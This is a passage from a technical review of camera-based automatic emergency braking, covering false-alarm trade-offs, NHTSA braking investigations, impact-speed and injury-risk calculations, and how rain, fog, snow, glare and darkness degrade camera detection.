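The warning system in *Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* (2019) adds an assumed reaction time to the time the car needs to stop, and warns when the TTC falls below the total. This leaves a generous margin, because a car braking steadily to a halt covers half the distance it would have covered in the same time at constant speed. It can therefore start braking when the TTC is as low as half its stopping time and still avoid a collision.

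*Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) simulates prototype systems that brake lightly, at 4 m/s², when the time to collision (TTC) is between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, and at 9 m/s² in an emergency. Suppose a car with such a system is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian and its brakes respond instantly. It slows to 27 km/h by the time the TTC falls to 0.5 seconds, and full braking then stops it about half a metre short of the pedestrian. Light braking is a low-risk way to gain time, since an unnecessary touch of the brakes is much less dangerous than an unnecessary emergency stop.

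Confirmation also takes time. Pan and colleagues normally require three urgent scans in a row. At ten scans a second, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first. If the software does not yet know an object's speed, two scans showing it inside the stopping distance are enough, or one if the object is very close and blocks much of the corridor.

Hiratsuka and colleagues require six distance measurements, taken at ten a second, because a closing speed calculated from fewer would be too noisy. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between the first and the sixth. After one missed detection, the system discards the track and restarts the count, so a detector that misses a pedestrian every few frames might never trigger the brakes, even if it detects that pedestrian most of the time. A tracker that keeps the track through short gaps in detection avoids this, but may also keep tracking an object that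 isn't there.

Production systems can also fail to brake in conditions within the limits of UN Regulation 152, the international rule for AEB on cars. *Will it stop?* (2026) analysed 12 track runs in which cars approached a dummy vehicle under such conditions, and in five of them the system did not intervene. The car's speed varied about six times as much in those five runs as in the seven successful ones. These changes may have led the software to register the driver as in control, but 12 runs are too few to establish the cause.

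### Why makers delay braking

Almost none of the frames that a car's camera records show an emergency. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* gives 500,000 miles, roughly 800,000 km, as the average distance between crashes for conventional cars. Suppose a real emergency arises once in that distance and lasts two seconds, and that the car averages 40 km/h while its camera records 25 frames a second. Over the 800,000 km, the camera records 1.8 billion frames, of which 50 show the emergency.

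If a false alarm began in only one frame in a million, the software would raise 1,800 false alarms for each real emergency. A car that braked on every alarm would make an unwanted emergency stop about every 440 km, or once in 11 hours of driving.

Waiting for confirmation removes most of these alarms, but a shadow or a reflection can last for many frames. If one false alarm in 100 gets through, there are still 18 false alarms for each real emergency, or one false alarm every 44,000 km. A driver who covers 15,000 km a year would experience one about every three years, and a million such drivers would experience about 340,000 a year in total.

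These rates are illustrative. Emergencies end in near misses more often than in crashes, although many crashes are of kinds that AEB cannot prevent. Even if real emergencies were ten times as frequent as assumed, false alarms would still outnumber them by almost two to one after confirmation.

How rare must unwanted braking be? Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise from the limits of a driving function rather than from a broken part. In that example, AEB must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If A is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre, and α the accepted chance of passing a system that is really worse than that, the car must complete a distance of

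τ = −ln(α) / A

without a single unintended braking. With α at 5 per cent and A at one per 800,000 km, the distance is 2.4 million km. The true requirement would be longer, since only some crashes are rear-end collisions. The few staged scenes in a legal false-activation test cannot reveal a rate this low.

The comparison is stricter than necessary, because most unwanted braking does not end in a crash. Betschinske and colleagues show how to allow for this by dividing A by the probability that an unwanted braking leads to harm. If that probability were one in 100, the acceptable rate would rise to one unwanted braking every 8,000 km, and the imaginary car above would pass easily. Its drivers might still lose confidence in the system and switch it off.

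Counting unwanted braking also takes some judgement. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) treats an intervention as correct if a collision would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe that outcome, so the method assumes an inattentive driver who does not brake and projects the paths of everyone else. For the system in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026), experts manually reviewed every activation in the first 10 million km, and a second check followed.

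### What fewer false alarms cost in misses

According to *Vision Zero* (2019), makers tune AEB for an extremely low rate of false alarms and accept more misses in return. Hiratsuka and colleagues measured this trade-off for a camera-only system by replaying recorded drives in simulation and counting how often different settings would have triggered the brakes. Their first settings braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but also braked in 29 of 46 drives without any incident.

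Cars parked along the kerb caused most of the false alarms. When a parked car is seen at an angle, the box around it is wider than the car's footprint on the road, so the box's bottom corner can appear to stick out into the lane. In response, the researchers used only the middle 40 per cent of each box's bottom edge, narrowed the corridor from 1.6 to 1.3 metres on either side of the path, and raised the trigger from 2 to 3 m/s². With the settings they chose, the system braked a second early in 29 of the 41 collisions, and also braked in 19 of 62 drives without incident. An even stricter version reduced these counts to 24 and 15.

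In 150 simulated scenes, the chosen system reduced the average number with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. But in the first set of runs, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. Half of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in that set involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side. The corridor had been narrowed to reduce false alarms, so these obstacles entered it too late or not at all.

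The results probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers tuned it on the same 150 scenes they used to test it. Its false-alarm rates also do not apply to production cars. The simulation's scoring did not penalise the car for being hit from behind, so it favoured early braking more than real driving would.

### The Tesla investigation

The best-known complaints about unwanted braking concern Tesla models from which the company had recently removed radar. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). It initially estimated that 416,000 cars were involved, but the final figure was 695,000.

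NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical complaint. A car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) in one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Together, NHTSA and Tesla had received about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, none of which involved a crash or injury.

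NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2 July 2026). Its main reason was the low demonstrated hazard, since the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicles behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Tesla had also released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

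The case provides little evidence about AEB itself, because the braking occurred only while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced assistance functions was on, and NHTSA calls it "separate and distinct" from AEB. It is more informative about cameras, because some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests that the early camera-only software was more prone to false alarms. But publicity also affected the number of complaints, so their rise and fall does not measure the fault precisely.

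Unwanted braking also happens in cars with radar. In 2024 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into inadvertent AEB activation in the Honda CR-V and Accord, citing 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the problem. The complaints concern AEB itself, and the reported harm is far greater than in the Tesla case. In July 2026, Honda's *Product Update* (2026) announced new collision-braking software for 2018–20 Accords and most 2017–19 CR-Vs.

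### What a delay costs

A system that brakes at the last moment has no reserve if the camera is late. Take a car at speed v that can brake at a steady deceleration a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which at 50 km/h and 9 m/s² is 10.7 metres. Suppose the software plans to begin braking at exactly this distance from a pedestrian standing in the road, but begins Δt seconds late. The car has then used up vΔt of the distance at full speed. Its speed at impact follows from the usual relation between speed and braking distance:

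v_impact² = v² − 2a × (v²/(2a) − vΔt) = 2avΔt

v_impact = √(2avΔt)

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels an extra 4.2 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at 31 km/h. Impact speed rises with the square root of the delay, so the first fraction of a second adds the most speed. A delay of only 0.1 seconds leads to an impact at 18 km/h, and 0.5 seconds to one at 40 km/h. At 0.77 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian before it starts braking and hits them at the full 50 km/h.

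An error in distance has the same effect as a delay. If a car that would otherwise have stopped just in time begins braking Δd metres too close, its impact speed is √(2aΔd), where a is its deceleration, whatever speed it was travelling at. Braking one metre too close therefore results in an impact at 15 km/h, even if the car was travelling at 100 km/h.

This calculation counts only unplanned delays. A maker that knows its software needs 0.2 seconds for confirmation can set the trigger 0.2 seconds earlier, but this causes more false alarms. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, there may be no time to trigger earlier, and then every frame used for confirmation adds to the impact speed. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes an earlier simulation study in which a faster response and an earlier trigger both avoided more pedestrian collisions.

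Rain can use up the reserve in another way, because wet tyres grip less. Suppose the software times its braking for 9 m/s² but the road allows only a′ = 6 m/s², a plausible value for a wet road. Even with no delay, the car reaches the pedestrian at

v_impact = v × √(1 − a′/a)

which is 29 km/h. Stopping from 50 km/h now takes 16.1 metres instead of 10.7, so the software would have to brake almost 0.4 seconds earlier. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* describes a method that does this by raising the TTC threshold as grip falls. The difficulty is knowing the grip in advance, since a car can measure it directly only once its tyres begin to slip.

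Bad weather can cause both faults at once, and their effects combine as follows:

v_impact² = v² × (1 − a′/a) + 2a′vΔt

With 6 m/s² of grip and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the impact speed is 38.5 km/h. The pedestrian is much worse off than with either fault alone, although the combined impact speed is not the sum of the two separate ones. All these figures assume a level road and brakes that reach full force immediately.

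### From impact speed to injury

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) provides a way to convert these speeds into risks. It is based on 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over, in Michigan between 2015 and 2022 and in California, New Jersey and Texas in 2022. Severe crashes were over-represented in the records, so the researchers weighted the cases to match the national pattern of injuries.

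Their formula for the probability of a serious or fatal injury, with age, sex and vehicle height at the sample's averages, reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091 × (v − 42.79)))

where v is the impact speed in km/h. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) gives a broken bone that protrudes from the skin as an example of a serious injury. A separate formula gives the risk of death.

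| Car approaching at 50 km/h | Impact speed | Serious or fatal injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 0.1 s late | 18 km/h | 6% | under 1% |
| Wet road, braking timed for a dry one | 29 km/h | 15% | about 1% |
| Dry road, 0.3 s late | 31 km/h | 18% | about 1% |
| Wet road and 0.3 s late | 38.5 km/h | 30% | 2% |
| No braking | 50 km/h | 55% | 8% |

*Risks calculated from Monfort and Mueller's formulas for an average pedestrian and vehicle in their sample.*

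Even with both faults, late braking reduces the risk of serious injury to little more than half what it would be without braking, and the risk of death to about a quarter. Perfectly timed braking would have avoided the impact.

The percentages are uncertain. Monfort and Mueller estimate that each extra km/h multiplies the odds of serious injury by 1.10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.13. An increase from 31 to 50 km/h could therefore multiply the odds by between 3.6 and 10. The article also gives inconsistent figures for the risk of serious injury, 50 per cent at 49 km/h but 62 per cent at 50 km/h in a later passage. The formula and the IIHS summary support the lower figure.

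The average also combines vehicles that pose very different risks. At 56 km/h, the estimated risk of serious injury is 52 per cent for a car with a bonnet of median height and 91 per cent for a pickup of median height, whose front edge is 33 cm higher. At 24 km/h, the risks are similar, at 9 and 11 per cent. The curve for American cars alone is close to one from German crashes, so the figures in the table probably overstate the risk in countries where most vehicles are ordinary cars. They understate it for older pedestrians, and the study excluded children, whose height changes where the vehicle strikes them.

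## What rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness do to the image

Fog lowers contrast across the whole scene, especially for distant objects. A raindrop on the windscreen can hide one pedestrian while the rest of the image stays sharp. In darkness, too little light reaches the sensor. All of these can make the system miss a pedestrian or vehicle, and most also blur or shift the edges that the software uses to measure distance.

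### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets, mostly between 1 and 40 micrometres across. They scatter some of a pedestrian's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, adds the two effects at each pixel:

I = J·e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd))

Here, I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness in clear air, d is the distance to the object, and A is the brightness of the fog. The coefficient β measures how dense the fog is.

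Meteorological visibility, V, is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 5 per cent. Setting e^(−βV) to 0.05 gives

V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses this relation to add fog to simulated driving scenes, with β set to 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre for visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. These are all dense fogs, since fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 km (*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, 2026).

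When visibility is 100 metres, about 22 per cent of an object's contrast survives at 50 metres (e^(−0.03 × 50) ≈ 0.22). Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 in clear air, the wall just behind it has 90, and the fog has 200. At 50 metres the camera records 164 for the coat and 175 for the wall, so the difference shrinks from 50 to 11. The sensor's noise does not shrink, so the detector's confidence falls and may drop below the threshold.

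Fog is a bigger problem at high speed because the camera has to detect objects from further away. On a dry road, a car at 50 km/h needs about 11 metres to stop, and in this fog an object at that distance keeps 72 per cent of its contrast. At 130 km/h the car needs about 72 metres, and an object that far away keeps only 12 per cent of its contrast.

According to *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), the model's constant A is generally valid only for daytime images, because at night each lamp lights the fog around it. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), a method for changing the weather in driving videos, instead adds up the scattered light from every lamp. It assumes that droplets scatter light mostly forwards, and its settings make the light scattered straight ahead about 700 times as strong as the light scattered straight back. Oncoming headlamps therefore produce large halos.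 Droplets scatter only a small share of the light from a car's own headlamps back towards the camera, but the beam is so strong just ahead of the car that this share can still cover the image with what *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) calls veiling glare.

### Rain in the air

Rain more than a few metres away acts like thin fog, because each pixel covers many drops at once. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculate the share of light that gets through as

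e^(−0.312 × R^0.67 × d)

where R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour and d is the distance in kilometres. Rain counts as heavy from about 8 mm/h, and 50 mm/h is a cloudburst.

| Condition | Visibility | Contrast left at 20 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, 10 mm/h | 2,050 m | 97% | 93% | 86% |
| Rain, 50 mm/h | 700 m | 92% | 81% | 65% |
| Rain, 100 mm/h | 440 m | 87% | 71% | 51% |
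| Fog, β = 0.018 | 165 m | 70% | 41% | 17% |
| Fog, β = 0.03 | 100 m | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| Fog, β = 0.06 | 50 m | 30% | 5% | under 1% |

*Calculated from the two formulas above.*

Tests with artificial rain show much larger losses. *The Impact of Rain on Image Quality From Sensors* (2025), from the University of Galway and the camera supplier Valeo, reports that rain at 38 mm/h reduced contrast at 30 metres by up to 70 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent the formula predicts. Hasirlioglu and Riener (2019), in *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions*, photographed a dummy car 10 metres away through indoor rain at 100 mm/h. The rain weakened the car's edges in the image by 49 per cent, even though the camera stood outside the rain and no drops reached its lens.

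Drop size may explain part of the gap. The nozzles in Hasirlioglu and Riener's chamber produce many small drops, and a given amount of water scatters more light as small drops than as large ones. Natural rain at the same rate may therefore have less effect. Hasirlioglu and Riener also cite an earlier laboratory study in which rain at about 40 mm/h had almost no effect on the corners that software picks out in an image, but rain at 130 mm/h had a strong effect. In *A Study on the Impact of Rain on Object Detection*, Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2025) also isolated the effect of rain in the air and found that it grew with distance and varied between detectors.

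Raindrops close to the camera appear as streaks. Tremblay and colleagues calculate that in rain of 50 mm/h only 1.24 per cent of drops fill at least one pixel, and nearly all the visible ones are within 4 metres of the camera. A drop 2 mm across falls at about 6.5 metres per second. It would leave a streak about 23 pixels long in a 5-millisecond exposure if it were 2 metres from the earlier example camera, which has a focal length of 1,400 pixels.

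By day such a streak is faint, because the drop passes any one point in about 0.3 milliseconds and so affects only 6 per cent of the exposure. Streaks also change completely from one frame to the next, so a tracker that requires several matching detections will reject most of the false objects they cause.

### Drops on the windscreen

A raindrop on the glass stays in place for many frames and acts as a small lens. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) describes how the drop bends light from a wide area into the camera, forming an upside-down image of the scene. The camera focuses on distant objects, so the drop appears as a blurred patch.

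Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024), in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, placed single drops of increasing size on a windscreen between a camera and a pedestrian. Without a drop, the detector's confidence was above 95 per cent. The image lost much of its sharpness once the drop was about 2 mm wide, and above about 3 mm the confidence fell below the 80 per cent threshold for a detection. The lens opening is about 2.3 mm wide, which would explain these sizes, since some of the pedestrian's light can still pass beside a smaller drop. A drop exactly in front of the pedestrian is the worst case. Several of the researchers work for Lynred, which makes competing thermal sensors.

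At longer range, a single drop on the windscreen can easily cover a whole pedestrian. If the glass is 5 cm in front of the lens, a 3 mm drop spans about 84 pixels in the example camera's image, while an adult 40 metres away is 61 pixels tall and 18 wide. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) makes the stronger claim that a single drop can easily incapacitate a camera. This is plausible for a drop on the lens itself, but a drop on the windscreen blocks only a small part of the view.

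More rain hits the glass as a car goes faster. In *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances*, Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab (2022) take the rain reaching the front of a car to be 1.4 times the natural rate at 50 km/h, 4 times at 75 km/h and 10 times at 100 km/h. In their wind tunnel, light rain at 100 km/h therefore delivered about as much water as heavy rain at 50 km/h. Their sevenfold increase between 50 and 100 km/h looks too steep, because simple geometry suggests that doubling the speed should only about double the water reaching an upright pane. Their camera sat behind a flat plastic cover with no wiper, and in heavy rain at 100 km/h only small areas of the image stayed in focus.

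Even a dry windscreen changes the focus slightly. In a test in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023), adding the windscreen reduced the contrast of fine detail from 52 to 39 per cent in one direction and raised it from about 46 to 53 per cent in the other.

### The wiper cycle

In rain, a camera behind the windscreen has its clearest view just after the wiper passes. *Effect of Adherent Rain on Vision-Based Object Detection Algorithms* (Hamzeh, El-Shair and Rawashdeh, 2020) measures how much drops on the glass impair detection by comparing frames taken through a wet windscreen with clear frames taken immediately after a wipe.

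A wiper that makes 45 full cycles a minute and passes the camera twice per cycle, at even intervals, clears the glass every 0.67 seconds, or about every 17 frames at 25 frames a second. If Pao and colleagues' figures are right, light rain at 100 km/h would put about 31 cubic millimetres of water on a 5 by 10 cm patch of glass in that time, equivalent to about seven drops 2 mm across. Heavy rain at the same speed would bring about 43 such drops, so the view could deteriorate badly before the next wipe.

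The blade also blocks the camera as it passes. Josh Van Wynsberghe, an engineer at the American Automobile Association, says in Grant's *Seeing in the rain* (2022) that this can make a car lose track of lane markings in heavy rain. A blade probably hides a given pedestrian for only a frame or two, and a good tracker can keep following the pedestrian through that gap. But the simulated braking system by Hiratsuka and colleagues needs six measurements in a row, taken at ten a second, and restarts its count after a single missed detection. With a wipe every 0.67 seconds, it would usually only just reach six before the blade returned, and one more missed detection in that time would stop it from reaching six.

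### Spray and the wet road

Tyres push some water aside and pick up more in their grooves, which they throw off as a spray of fine drops. The amount of spray grows with speed and with the depth of water on the road, according to *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023). Spray can therefore be thick even when little or no rain is falling.

Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, fitted water nozzles to the back of a car and had it overtake and cut in front of a test car, whose wipers ran at full speed. With the test car at 60 km/h and the spraying car at 70, spray blocked the camera for 3 to 4 seconds, as judged by whether a person could steer safely by the image. At 80 and 100 km/h, the spraying car pulled away sooner and the blockage lasted about a second. The detector reliably recognised the spraying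 car by day, but at night it often lost the car at distances of 8 to 16 metres. Detection recovered once the test car had left the spray, even though the cloud still hung behind the spraying car, so water on the windscreen appears to impair detection more than water in the air.

A wet road also reflects the vehicles on it. Hasirlioglu and Riener saw a faint reflection beneath the dummy car in their camera images. By day, such reflections mainly make it harder for the software to find where the car meets the road.

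Which of these effects matters most depends on how hard it is raining. At 10 mm/h and below, haze removes less than a tenth of the contrast at 50 metres, so drops on the glass, spray and reflections must cause most of the image degradation. Haze becomes a serious problem only in a cloudburst, when the wipers are also least able to keep up. Walz and colleagues estimate that roads in North America and Europe are wet enough for spray about 100 times a year, compared with five occurrences of heavy rainfall and 12 of dense fog.

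### Snow

Snowflakes are larger than raindrops and fall much more slowly, at about 1 metre per second. A flake therefore covers the same pixels for more of the exposure and appears as a pale blob. It also blocks the light behind it, whereas a raindrop distorts that light but lets most of it through. The fog model does not describe snow well because the flakes are unevenly spread in space and time. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) makes the same point about rain.

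Phil Magney of the testing company VSI Labs tells Grant that snow on the ground hides lane lines, dazzles cameras with reflected light and lets ice build up over sensors. Without lane lines, the software loses one way of finding the horizon, which it needs when using the road surface to measure distance. Deep snow can also hide a pedestrian's shoes. A dark coat stands out against snow, but the camera shortens its exposure because the snow is bright, so detail within the coat disappears.

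Ice or packed snow on the windscreen can block the camera's view completely, and the wiper may not reach or remove it. US DOT's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) reports closed-track tests of five vehicles, in which rain and ice disrupted systems with both radar and a camera, though less consistently than they disrupted a vision-only system.

### Low sun and oncoming headlamps

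The sun's disc is only about 13 pixels wide in the example camera's image. Sunlight causes more trouble when it scatters inside the lens and off dirt, scratches and water on the windscreen. The scattered light adds brightness across the image, much as fog does, but it affects near and far objects alike.

A pedestrian with a brightness of 100 against a background of 150 is darker by 50, or 33 per cent of the background's brightness. If a veil of stray light adds 1,000 to both, the difference is still 50, but that is only about 4 per cent of the background's new brightness. The camera must also shorten its exposure to avoid overloading the sensor, so it collects less of the light that distinguishes the pedestrian from the background. High dynamic range cannot remove stray light that has already spread over the pedestrian's pixels.

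A low sun behind a pedestrian leaves a dark outline with little detail. Drops on the windscreen make the glare worse. Each drop gathers light from a field about 165 degrees wide, so one in front of a shaded pedestrian can direct sunlight into the pixels where the pedestrian appears.

Oncoming headlamps create a similar veil at night, strongest around the lamps. A pedestrian crossing just in front of them may appear as a clear silhouette, while one standing beside them can be hidden by the glare.

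### Darkness

At night, away from street lamps, a camera depends on the car's headlamps. Jobert and colleagues say that the headlamp light reflected back to the camera falls with the fourth power of distance, which is true of the total light from a pedestrian. The light on each pixel falls only with the square of distance, but a more distant pedestrian also covers fewer pixels. At 40 metres, each pixel covering the pedestrian receives a quarter of the light it would at 20 metres, and the camera receives a sixteenth as much light from the pedestrian as a whole.

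The camera can compensate for low light with a longer exposure, but then anything that moves across the image blurs. If a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's image moves about one pixel during a 5-millisecond exposure. During a 30-millisecond exposure it moves about six pixels, which is a sixth of the person's width.

Amplifying the signal avoids the blur of a longer exposure but makes noise more visible. The number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly by about its square root, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1 per cent, and one that collects 100 varies by about 10 per cent, which can hide the difference between a dark coat and a dark verge. Brightening the image afterwards does not recover the missing light. *ProvRain* (Varathakumaran and Paramanandham, 2025) reports that brightening night-time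 driving images made vehicle lights easier to see but also strengthened noise and reflections, especially in rain.

### Why rain at night is worse than either alone

On a rainy night, the camera receives little light from a pedestrian and much more from lamps, lit raindrops and reflections. Headlamps light up the nearest drops, which appear as bright streaks against a dark background, and a long exposure makes the streaks longer. Drops on the windscreen spread the light from each lamp into a large bright patch. The wet road reflects much of the car's own headlamp beam forwards, away from the camera, so the road looks darker. It also reflects oncoming lamps towards the camera, and Varathakumaran and Paramanandham found that software mistook such reflections for vehicle lights.

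Walz and colleagues' tests with parked cars show how strongly these effects combine. The target car was 10 metres ahead, the wipers were running, and frames showing the blade were excluded. In clear air, the detector's average precision was 100 per cent both by day and at night. Spray reduced it to 71 per cent by day and 29 per cent at night. When the car ahead also had its brake lights on, average precision was 94 per cent in clear air but under 4 per cent in spray. This was one scene with artificial spray, but the result is worrying for emergency braking because brake lights are on when the car ahead is slowing down.

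### How blurred edges distort distance

In rain, a detector can recognise an object but put its box in the wrong place. Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, ran seven detectors on real daytime images from dashboard cameras. They found no consistent loss of detection in rain, but errors in the position of the box rose slightly for six of the seven. The "rainy" label on these images covers everything from a downpour to a road still wet after rain. In Walz and colleagues' much harsher daytime spray, the detector often found the car but drew its box inaccurately. Average precision fell from 71 to 15 per cent when a box had to overlap the true one by 70 per cent, rather than 50, to count as correct.

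The flat-road method is especially vulnerable because it relies on the point where an object meets the road. In the image from the example camera, mounted 1.3 metres up, the tyres of a car 40 metres away appear 45.5 pixels below the horizon. If a reflection leads the software to place the tyres 3 pixels too low, it calculates a distance of 37.5 metres and may brake early. Spray can cause a larger error in the opposite direction. If it hides the lowest 30 cm of the car and the software treats the lowest visible edge as the point where the car meets the road, the calculated distance is 52 metres, and the braking may come far too late.

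Methods that estimate distance from an object's size are less sensitive to the road but still need sharp edges. In Hasirlioglu and Riener's rain chamber, the box around the dummy car grew by 6 per cent in area, or about 3 per cent in width. That error would make a car 40 metres away seem 1.2 metres closer. The detector was an old design, so newer ones may place the box more accurately.

The estimate of time to collision (TTC) loses the most accuracy. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 40 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, height errors of half a pixel already made the calculated TTC noticeably wrong. If blurred edges raise those errors to 1.5 pixels, the software calculates about 8 seconds or 1.7 seconds, depending on the direction of the errors, when the true figure is 2.8.

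## How far detection accuracy falls in bad weather

In real driving images, detectors lose more accuracy at night than in rain, fog or snow, and they lose more for pedestrians than for cars. The size of the loss is much less certain. Results range from almost no change to almost total failure, depending on how researchers produced the weather and which images they trained the detector on.

### A production-grade camera on a test track

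Most studies test research detectors, but *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a paper by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues for the 2026 Enhanced Safety of Vehicles (ESV) conference, tests an automotive-grade camera with its built-in detection software, alongside a long-range radar. The researchers work for the testing company Applus+ IDIADA and for Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe. The robustness layers are realistic variations, such as darkness, rain or a change in the other car's heading, that Euro NCAP's 2026 assessment adds to its standard test scenarios.

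Robots drove the test car through Euro NCAP's scenarios with a dummy car as the target, while satellite positioning recorded the true distance to within 2 cm. The researchers then calculated how often each sensor reported the target at each distance. They rejected a detection only if its position error exceeded both 5 metres and 15 per cent of the true distance, so a position that was 14 metres off still counted when the target was 100 metres away.

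Darkness reduced the camera's performance the most. At night the camera detected the target much less often and made larger errors in distance and speed, while the radar was not significantly affected. Changing the target's heading also reduced the camera's detection rate between 100 and 150 metres and increased its distance errors at shorter range. Roadside clutter made no clear difference.

These tests covered only cars, and they did not include rain or fog, which Euro NCAP assesses mainly with data from public roads. Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating the control logic rather than fitting more accurate sensors. Recalibration may be enough for small changes in the target's speed or heading, but it cannot make the system brake for a car that the camera has not detected. Perez and colleagues also expect the weather layers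 to affect perception significantly.

### Weather added to clear images

Researchers can add artificial weather to clear images to change the conditions while keeping the traffic the same. KITTI-C does this to the German KITTI images, using 13 kinds of disturbance, including snow, frost and fog but not rain, at up to five levels of severity. Hu and colleagues trained two single-camera 3D detectors, MonoFlex and MonoGround, on 3,712 clear images and tested them on 3,769 of the altered ones. They counted a detection as correct if the predicted and real boxes shared at least 50 per cent of their combined volume for a car, or 25 per cent for a pedestrian.

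| Detector and condition | Cars | Cars, with adaptation | Pedestrians | Pedestrians, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoFlex, snow | 5.1% | 29.1% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| MonoFlex, frost | 12.9% | 29.8% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| MonoFlex, fog | 7.7% | 38.4% | 1.8% | 12.7% |
| MonoGround, snow | 2.0% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| MonoGround, frost | 6.6% | 30.7% | 0.7% | 12.4% |
| MonoGround, fog | 3.1% | 37.3% | 0.7% | 15.5% |

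*Average precision in 3D at the highest severity, from Hu and colleagues.*

Hu and colleagues give no score for the clear images. MonoFlex scored 45.3 per cent for cars under the disturbance that affected it least, a slight brightening, so its clear-weather score is probably at least about that high. Relative to 45.3 per cent, even the mildest fog cut its accuracy for cars by more than half, to 19.7 per cent, and the most severe fog cut it by over 80 per cent. Pedestrian scores were lower throughout, but without a clear-weather figure we cannot tell whether they fell by a larger share than car scores.

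The columns marked "with adaptation" give the scores when the detector kept adjusting its own settings as images arrived, without human labels. Hu and colleagues' method pushes the network towards more definite classifications, giving extra weight to low-confidence objects. It also favours smooth surfaces across neighbouring points on a detected object, which steadies the distance estimates. Averaged over all 13 disturbances, it raised MonoFlex's score from 4.5 to 23.0 per cent for cars and from 0.9 to 7.2 per cent for pedestrians. TENT, an older and simpler method, reached 19.7 and 6.3 per cent.

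Adaptation adds no information to the image, so if it can restore most of the accuracy for cars in severe fog, the cars must still have been visible, and the original detector failed largely because the images differed from those it was trained on. Much of the loss in such tests is therefore a training problem, and the tests overestimate the loss for a system trained on bad weather.

The recovery may be harder to achieve on the road. KITTI-C presents thousands of images with the same disturbance, whereas a car may drive into a fog bank seconds before an emergency. The method processes 16 images at a time, which a camera takes 0.64 seconds to record at 25 frames a second. It took 32 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with 26 without adaptation, but this was on a powerful desktop graphics card.

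A more realistic way of adding fog accounts for distance. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, estimated the distance to each part of 7,481 KITTI images and then applied the exponential fog law, with visibility down to 50 metres. They also varied darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. They scored three detectors on vehicles at least 25 pixels tall, using F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

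In clear images, YOLO11s scored 0.782, Faster R-CNN 0.734 and RT-DETR-L 0.699. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, combined with the strongest darkening, the order reversed, and RT-DETR-L scored 0.667, Faster R-CNN 0.663 and YOLO11s 0.643. But across all 4,201 combinations, YOLO11s reached the pass mark of 0.65 in 72 per cent of cases, Faster R-CNN in 54 per cent and RT-DETR-L in only 12 per cent. RT-DETR-L lost little in fog and darkness, but its score in clear images was so close to the pass mark that a small drop could put it below.

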